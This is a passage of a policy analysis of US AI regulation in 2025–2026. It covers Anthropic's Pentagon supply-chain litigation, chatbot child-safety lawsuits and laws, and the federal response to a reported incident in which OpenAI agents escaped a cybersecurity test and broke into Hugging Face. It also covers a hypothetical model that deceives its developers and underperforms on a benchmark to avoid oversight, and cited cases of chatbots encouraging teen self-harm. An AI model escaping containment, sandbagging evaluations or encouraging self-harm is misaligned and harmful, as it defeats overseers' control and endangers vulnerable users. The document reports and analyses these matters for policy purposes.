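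Lin also thought the officials' conduct contradicted their fears, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check." MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government had also kept discussing possible uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model.

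The appeals court in Washington decided the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law, § 4713, defines supply chain risk more broadly than § 3252 because it covers what any person might do to a system, not just an adversary. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions and saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but it ruled on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since the company builds restrictions into Claude, the majority found, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop the model from doing something that officials considered necessary and authorised.

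That reasoning could apply well beyond one contract. Every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests, including those for help with biological weapons, and safety advocates have spent years asking for such safeguards. If the reason for a restriction is irrelevant, the Pentagon could in principle treat any of these safeguards as a supply chain risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

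Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic has said it is considering a further appeal.

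## Child safety and mental health

Harm to children gives politicians a reason to be strict with American AI companies, while rivalry with China gives them a reason to be lenient. The people campaigning for strictness are often bereaved parents. AI safety advocates joined this campaign after others had started it. They allied with child safety groups in 2025, when Congress threatened state laws that both wanted to keep.

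### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose service lets people create artificial characters and talk to them. She said he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. She also sued Google, which had hired the start-up's founders.

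In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over their son's death. Adam had first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents allege that it became his main confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see that he was suicidal and offered to help him write a suicide note. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, an opinion column in favour of regulation, quotes their complaint at length.

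The Raine case mattered more to people worried about frontier models because it involved ChatGPT, the best-known product of a leading developer, rather than Character.AI, a specialised role-play service. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to direct people in distress to help, but acknowledged that this training could become less reliable in long conversations.

Both families told their stories to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm. A year later, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots, many involving children. One lawsuit concerns a 36-year-old man whose family says that Google's Gemini also encouraged him to commit mass violence.

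Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

### What the evidence shows

Talk of a wider mental health crisis soon followed. In *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) wrote that every month seemed to bring new stories of chatbots pushing users into psychosis, self-harm and suicide. Such stories cannot show how common these harms are.

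The chat logs are the most detailed evidence. They can show that a chatbot gave a child dangerous replies, which is serious in itself, but it is much harder to establish whether the child would have lived without the chatbot. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) noted that Sewell had been struggling with his mental health, and logs alone cannot show how much of that was due to the chatbot and how much to the rest of his life.

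In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week sent ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to Hayden, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million to over 900 million in about a year, so this was somewhere between one user in 500 and one in 900. The estimate measures distress among users, who may have felt suicidal before they opened the app, but it also shows how often a chatbot could mishandle such a conversation. Hayden also cites surveys in which three in four teenagers had used chatbots and one in three used them daily, though these measure exposure rather than harm.

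Randomised trials come closer to measuring effects, but two of the best known, both from 2025, studied adults. Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with mental health problems. Symptoms of depression fell by about half among its users, much more than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial is weak evidence of what happens when a teenager talks to a general-purpose chatbot alone.

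Suicide is also so rare that trials of this size would almost certainly miss an effect on it. There is good evidence that chatbots have sometimes given dangerous replies to vulnerable young people, but only weak evidence that they have raised the rate of suicide or mental illness among the young. Legislators can reasonably act on the dangerous replies without waiting for better evidence about those rates, since few people would defend a product that encourages a child to self-harm.

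### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have blocked laws on chatbots and deepfakes as well as laws on frontier models, which gave child safety and AI safety groups a common reason to oppose it. Some links between the groups already existed. Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored a California bill on frontier models in 2024, had joined a complaint to the FTC about Replika, a companion chatbot, in January 2025.

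The opponents of the moratorium wanted different things:

- Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children, wanted states to stay free to protect them. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), it also objected to making states choose between broadband money and their safety laws.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, which campaigns for safeguards on frontier models among other AI rules, opposed freezing state laws without a serious federal replacement. It helped to organise a coalition.
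- Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted to preserve state laws against the technology lobby. It counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and more than 130 advocacy groups among the opponents.
- The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted states to be able to protect their citizens, as it wrote in EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).
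- Seventeen Republican governors urged Congress to drop the ban. One of them, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, later presented its defeat as a victory for children.

This was frame bridging, and each group needed the others only to stop the bill.

Before the vote, senators had weakened the ban so that it would apply only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding, according to The Markup (2025). On 29 June Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a further compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate. The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reports that under the compromise the ban would last five years, and states could still regulate matters such as child online safety and the use of artists' voices, provided they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

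This condition undid the compromise. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, said the compromise did nothing to protect children and gave technology companies a new shield against lawsuits, IAPP reported. Advocates in New York doubted that the exemption would save their state's laws on children's data and social media feeds, according to WXXI News (2025). Late on 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban entirely. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to one at about 4:30 the next morning, with even Cruz voting for removal.

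The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Hours earlier, according to PBS, the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Once Blackburn changed sides, few senators had a reason to defend it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the moratorium failed partly because it threatened children's online safety laws, and also because it threatened artists and consumers. ARI had an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events supports him. Blackburn and Cruz had tried to exempt child safety, but the exemption was too weak to keep their compromise alive.

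State laws on frontier models survived because they were part of the same package. An obvious lesson for supporters of preemption was to offer a better exemption for children next time.

### Child safety laws in the states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users at the start, and regularly during long conversations, that they are talking to a machine. They must also have a procedure for directing users who express suicidal thoughts to help, and must protect minors from sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. Hayden points out that the law does not require companies to verify users' ages, and NPR reports that consumer advocates regard it as friendly to industry. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, backed by Common Sense Media, on the day he signed SB 243.

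Hayden counts ten chatbot laws in eight states between 2023 and 2025. New Hampshire made chatbot owners and operators criminally and civilly liable if their chatbots encourage a child towards sexual conduct, drugs, self-harm or violence. Texas banned AI systems that encourage self-harm or crime, and Illinois allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy, including therapy offered online with AI.

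In 2026 legislators in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon, Washington and other states introduced bills largely modelled on SB 243. NPR found similar language in bills from at least ten states, and much of it helped the industry. An anonymous source said the non-profit that worked on Colorado's bill had collaborated with Google, and a Republican legislator said a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor it.

Colorado's final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including products designed mainly for developers or researchers and those inside search engines. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. Sean Camacho, one of the law's sponsors, said the exemptions were needed for ordinary commercial uses, such as finding out how to fix a car. When a company knows a user is a minor, the law requires it to take "technically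 feasible" steps against sexual content and emotional dependence. A lawyer for several of the families objected that companies would decide for themselves what was feasible.

Company lobbyists have also used child safety for their own purposes. A governor who signs a weak chatbot law can claim to have dealt with the problem, which may end the opportunity for further AI legislation.

### The GUARD Act and its rivals

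Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most ambitious federal bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Its definition of an AI companion covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Companies would have to verify users' ages, and chatbots could not pose as doctors, lawyers or therapists.

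The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to none on 30 April 2026, with several of the parents watching. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the committee first narrowed the bill so that age checks would apply only to AI companions, not to all AI systems. Senators also softened a provision in an earlier draft that made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, but they raised the maximum fine to $250,000 for each offence.

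Age verification is the most disputed part of the bill. Companies could check a government document or rely on information that a bank, app store or device maker already holds. Some senators who voted for the bill worried about the security of this data. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups criticised the bill's language as too broad. Cruz's rival bill is based on family accounts that parents manage. Mullin (2026) objected to that approach on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

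The House passed its own package of child safety measures on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called it "toothless", and that summer a Senate committee advanced four different bills, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported. Lawmakers agree that children need protection but disagree about how to provide it. Any of these bills that has not passed Congress before the next Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

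### An exemption for children

On 11 December 2025, five months after losing the Senate vote, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order instructed two of his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy (Federal Register, 2025). It exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI from the proposal, but not laws on frontier models.

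The only law the order names as a target is a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. But it also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel AI developers to disclose or report information in ways that might violate the Constitution, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones. California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk that the order does not name, consists largely of duties to publish and report. Hayden writes that the administration has also cited New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as an example of a "woke" state law.

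The child safety exemption applies only to the draft legislation. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding, and neither measure has such an exemption. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* urged supporters to tell the administration that child safety laws were not overly burdensome.

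The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, puts children first. Officials recommended parental controls, age checks and features to reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm. They also asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and to leave state child-protection laws in force if they were "generally applicable", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A law written specifically for chatbots, such as SB 243, may not qualify.

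Under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because of its implications for foreign policy and national security. The framework contains no federal safety duties for frontier developers to replace the state ones. Security agencies would study the most capable models and plan for any concerns, in consultation with the companies. The two borrowed frames thus worked against each other, since national security was used to justify removing state rules on development, while child safety defined which state rules could stay.

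A writer for Tech Policy Press argued that the framework also broke the promise to children. Under it, families might be able to sue after a child was harmed, but states could not require companies to test their products before release. AI safety advocates want such tests too, so they and child safety advocates both stood to lose state testing requirements.

### What happens when one bill covers both

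Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and former Google sales manager, combined AI safety and child protection in one bill. His HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan for their frontier models and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 15 days, and employees who raised concerns could have sued over retaliation.

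The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Including a child protection plan was not enough to get the bill's other provisions passed. Opposing the White House did not end Fiefia's career, however, and in June he defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

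A bill proposed in Congress in 2026 would come close to formally separating child safety from AI safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. It also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In July the two followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but would leave state rules protecting minors in place.

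Success under the child safety frame can weaken support for the original aim. In July 2025 a senator could not vote to save chatbot laws without also saving laws on frontier models. With a reliable exemption for child safety laws, a senator could save the chatbot laws and give up the frontier model laws, and parents' groups would have less reason to object. AI safety groups would then have to defend state laws on catastrophic risk mostly by themselves.

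They have not yet lost those laws. The administration has so far used an order, a framework and a proposed FTC statement, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) emphasises that none of these is a statute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Trahan then proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors, which is closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates than anything in the chatbot bills.

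But pressure on the states can work without a federal statute. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado also passed a child-safety law for chatbots that year.

### Allies with different remedies

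The votes are the best reason for the alliance. Few AI safety proposals have won nearly as much support as the 99 Senate votes of July 2025 or the 22 committee votes of April 2026. The alliance also brings support from people whom AI safety groups would struggle to persuade alone. Hayden's memo, from an institute that works on marriage and the family, presents state rules on frontier models as part of a national consensus. Of the 276 state AI laws it examined, only 33 regulated companies that build or use AI, so the "patchwork" the administration complained about was small.

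Child safety cases also illustrate the fear of losing control of AI better than bioweapons do, because they do not depend on a terrorist misusing the model. If Adam Raine's parents are right, ChatGPT helped their teenage son write a suicide note during ordinary use, contrary to OpenAI's stated intentions and after the company had tested and released it. Legislators who have heard this testimony may find it easier to believe that developers do not fully control their models. The comparison is limited because Garcia and other parents also accuse companies of designing chatbots to win children's trust, which would be a deliberate business decision.

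The lawsuits may set useful precedents for holding developers liable. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including the claim that the chatbot app was a defective product. The case settled before an appeals court could confirm the ruling, so other judges need not follow it. New laws in California and Utah are more dependable. Hayden reports that companies there can no longer escape liability for harm to consumers by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A developer that lost control of a model would want to make that argument. Still, a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

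The alliance is weakest on remedies. An age check keeps a 15-year-old away from a companion chatbot, but neither age checks nor reminders that a chatbot is not human do anything about a frontier model that deceives its developers before release, when it has no customers. With AIDS, the security and health arguments led to the same remedy. Here only a few measures serve both causes, chiefly testing before release, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and liability, and companies and the White House have resisted these most.

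Age checks also divide the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Privacy groups helped defend the states' right to pass laws, and some now oppose laws that would make people show identification to use a chatbot. AI safety groups have to decide whether to back a measure that does little for their cause and may alienate allies.

Child advocates may come to feel used. Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana died by suicide at 13 after using Character.AI's chatbots. Camacho told Montoya that she could help shape Colorado's bill, but his office then went silent for weeks and introduced the bill without her input. Legislators and lobbyists treated her this way, not AI safety groups, but she would have reason to be wary of the next people who wanted her story. AI safety groups could justify that wariness if they accepted a federal law with strong rules for frontier models and weak ones for chatbots.

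Fiefia, who tried to join the two causes in one bill, now suggests dividing them between governments. At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, he said that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This division is sensible if Congress acts. Until it does, the states are the only American governments with binding rules on catastrophic risks, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah next year.

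## Cybersecurity and the incidents of 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI and trying to stop the states from writing their own. But by spring 2026, some of its senior officials were planning for the government to test the most capable models before release. They had changed their minds because one model was unusually good at finding software flaws.

Cyberattacks give safety advocates a stronger argument than bioweapons in one respect, because the danger is easier to demonstrate. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice start an epidemic, so researchers measure related skills and argue about what the results mean. A software company, by contrast, can check whether a flaw in its code lets an intruder in.

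### How Mythos changed the argument in Washington

In April Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. They included technology companies and financial institutions whose software much of the internet relies on. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because hackers might have used it against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI system with reshaping the administration's approach to AI.

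The government first tried informal control. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, which amounted to an improvised licence for a single model. In tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials scrutinised its wider release less.

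Trump's advisers could not agree on anything more regular. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government might review models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Many safety advocates had wanted something like this since 2023. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep the lead on evaluating models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. The agencies had a reasonable case, since CAISI's experts may lack both classified information and the most advanced hacking skills.

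Some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted him to go further. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute then published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent favoured government safety tests before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that pose a national security threat. The institute campaigns for such measures, and few people would defend releasing a model described as a national security threat. But Kahn also describes Republican worries about jobs, children's mental health and a technology that some Christians regard as a false god, so support for regulation on the right did not depend on concern about hacking.

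A developer's own warning started this first change of mind, so safety groups can claim little credit for it, but they were quick to use it. Michael Kleinman, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, told Kahn that Mythos was only the first model to pose a significant national security threat, and that pressure on the government would keep building.

### An order withdrawn and an order signed

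On 20 May the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI until March, had telephoned the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, made similar calls, according to Kahn.

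Under the draft, companies could have given security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Sacks feared that this voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. He also thought delays would help China. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. He thought the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

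Both sides therefore argued from national security. Officials who feared cyberattacks wanted to see the models early, and people who feared China wanted companies to release them without waiting. One unnamed source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Although the tests were presented as a defence against hackers, some people evidently still associated them with the safety advocates who had long asked for them.

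Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the withdrawn order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They acknowledged that participating companies would release their models later than others, and that reviewers might struggle to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. But they argued that the alternative was worse, because officials would keep getting access through back channels, without stable rules, and would rush to write much harsher ones after a serious attack.

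Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable changes. Officials had cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and had added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult. The same day, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to Mythos to about 200 organisations.

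### What the order covers

Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns the government's own computers. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their defences and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

The third section deals with frontier models. Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework in which a developer could do three things:

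- ask whether a model it is developing would be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose, together with officials, which partners get it early.

All of this is voluntary. The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Safety advocates therefore got no more than testing before release when a company agrees to it, which Britain's institute had already given them.

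McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) treats the order as a departure from the administration's earlier, mostly deregulatory orders. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, see more continuity, since President Biden had also secured voluntary promises of testing from AI companies in 2023 and Trump's order applies the same idea to cybersecurity. Both accounts are right, but the promises to Biden to test for safety in general covered more kinds of danger than the NSA's benchmark measures.

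Companies may not feel free to refuse. Levi and colleagues warn that those who stay out could be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic only three months earlier.

The government also used compulsion, despite the promise of no licensing. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote that officials had concluded the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Advocates had for years wanted the government to have the power to stop a model, and a trade law provided it, although the interruption was temporary. Lieu complained that the government had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument never designed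 for AI emergencies". There were no published thresholds and no steps between doing nothing and a shutdown.

### A deceptive model that cannot hack

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is excellent at research, strategy and persuasion but poor at breaking into computers. In the developer's own tests, the model sometimes hides what it is doing and behaves better when it appears to detect that people are watching. The developer asks the government whether the model is covered. The government bases its decision on the model's score on the NSA's benchmark and does not consider the evidence of deception. The score is below the threshold, so the model is not covered and the 30 days of government access never begin.

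Such a model could still do serious harm. Its developer might use it to help design and test the next model, and its reports on that model's safety would be worth very little. Officials might rely on its advice. People would already have given it access, so it would not need to break into anything.

A model that is very good at hacking would be covered even if it does exactly what its developers want. That is sensible as a defence against hackers, who could misuse such a model, but it doesn't test whether developers control their models.

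Defenders of the order could reply that this example is artificial, because the most capable models tend to be good at most things. A deceptive model powerful enough to cause alarm would probably also be a good hacker, so the NSA would get to examine it. This is a fair point, and it makes the definition wider in practice than on paper. But the NSA would be examining the model because of its hacking skills, and the order does not require examiners to look for deception. A model might also deliberately do badly on the benchmark to avoid scrutiny. Testers would have to check for this, because a list of hacking tasks would not reveal it by itself.

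Another difficulty is that the government gets access to a model shortly before outside partners do, when the developer may already have been running it internally for weeks or months. The incident that alarmed Congress that summer happened during this period of internal use. Developers can ask about models still under development, but they don't have to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's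 *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

The damage was modest, but advocates now had a real example of a danger they had mostly described through thought experiments and laboratory tests. A sceptic could reasonably object that this was a poorly contained exercise in which the models did what people had told them to do, since OpenAI had relaxed its normal restrictions for the test and was prompting the models to attempt advanced attacks. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), which announces a new caucus on AI safety, stresses instead that no human directed the breach. The accounts are compatible, because people told the models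 to hack but did not tell them to leave the test and hack another company.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public. The proposal came before the publicity, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows, so the incident explains the attention the bill received, and perhaps its prospects, but not its contents.

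### Why a loss of control looked like a hack

Legislators already knew how to deal with a break-in, which is a crime with a victim who can say when the intruder got in and what it reached. Congress outlawed unauthorised access to computers decades ago, and it has committees and agencies for the subject. When a model misleads its developers in a laboratory, the only evidence is a transcript, and experts may disagree about what it means. The setting also mattered, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test and policymakers in Washington already thought of frontier models as hackers because of Mythos.

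Legislators still raised loss of control when they talked about hacking. Lieu's office wrote that OpenAI's model "went rogue", and Whitesides's caucus lists loss of control beside misuse and national security. The connection between biological weapons and loss of control was hypothetical, but here a single event involved both hacking and loss of control. In an August television interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". He could hardly have made the same case for urgency by citing a study of deceptive answers.

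The frame has had more influence on the remedies. After a break-in, people build stronger walls, watch the doors and check identities. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, also introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act. In the announcement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, Palo Alto Networks praises the bill as a foundation for monitoring agents and verifying their identity. The company sells security products, so it may profit from this remedy, though that doesn't make the remedy wrong.

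An advantage of containment is that a developer can switch off a system without knowing why it misbehaved. By contrast, a law requiring developers to prove that their models' aims are good might be impossible to enforce, because nobody yet has a reliable way of reading those aims. But a system that is better at finding flaws is also better at finding them in its own containment, and OpenAI's models had escaped through a vulnerability that nobody knew about.

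The agents' aim therefore matters. Whitesides's office wrote that they had broken in to cheat on the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If they had wanted the answers, the developer could hide them better. But an interest in how the scoring works may come from training that rewards high scores, and stronger security would not remove it. Section 4 of Trump's order addresses the problem even less, because it tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and it would be hard to find anyone who intended this break-in.

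### Would the kill switch bill apply?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with loss of control more fully than Trump's order. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These include a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or hiding "a capability, intention, or action" from the people or programs monitoring it. They would also have to report unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

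This bill would cover the deceptive model that is bad at hacking, even if it had not yet hurt anybody. However, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its faults, and most evidence of deception so far has come from such tests. The developer in the example would have nothing to report until the model deceived someone in ordinary use.

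Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The department could argue that another company's live systems are not a controlled environment, so the test ended when the agents reached them. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the whole incident was "other structured testing", a term the bill leaves undefined. The bill might also not apply because it covers systems that companies offer to others and that earn them at least $500 million a year, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to this incident.

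The exemption has a sensible purpose. If the government could order a shutdown whenever a developer found deception in its own laboratory, developers would have a reason to stop looking. A duty to report serious test results, without the threat of a shutdown, would remove most of that incentive and still let the government know what developers were finding.

The endorsements in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) show how advocates adapted their case. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", so control systems would let American AI accelerate. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wrote about cyber operations, chemical and biological weapons and American leadership. He also cited models that had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves "in controlled testing", the kind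 of evidence the bill excludes. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called for the power to shut down AI systems "when they threaten national security". Only he added that preventing human extinction would need further work.

The emergency power also comes late, because the department could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had occurred. Its orders could stop a company from running a model but might not stop it from training the next one. After an order, companies would have to preserve the model files and activity records, so investigators could study why the system had acted as it did, though the bill does not require anyone to do so.

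### Competing bills and voluntary promises

Members of Congress have proposed very different responses to the same incidents. The table compares the order with the main federal bills as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Measure | Risks covered | Powers | In charge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Advanced hacking ability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, no licensing | NSA director decides which models count | Signed 2 June |
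| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting shutdown, concealment, unintended goals and serious unintended harm, all outside testing | Compulsory shutdown capability, incident reports, emergency orders, fines of up to $20 million a day | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risks, defined partly by deaths, injuries and damage | Published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports, emergency orders to suspend development or release | Commerce Department, with a new under secretary | In the House, with a revision under way |
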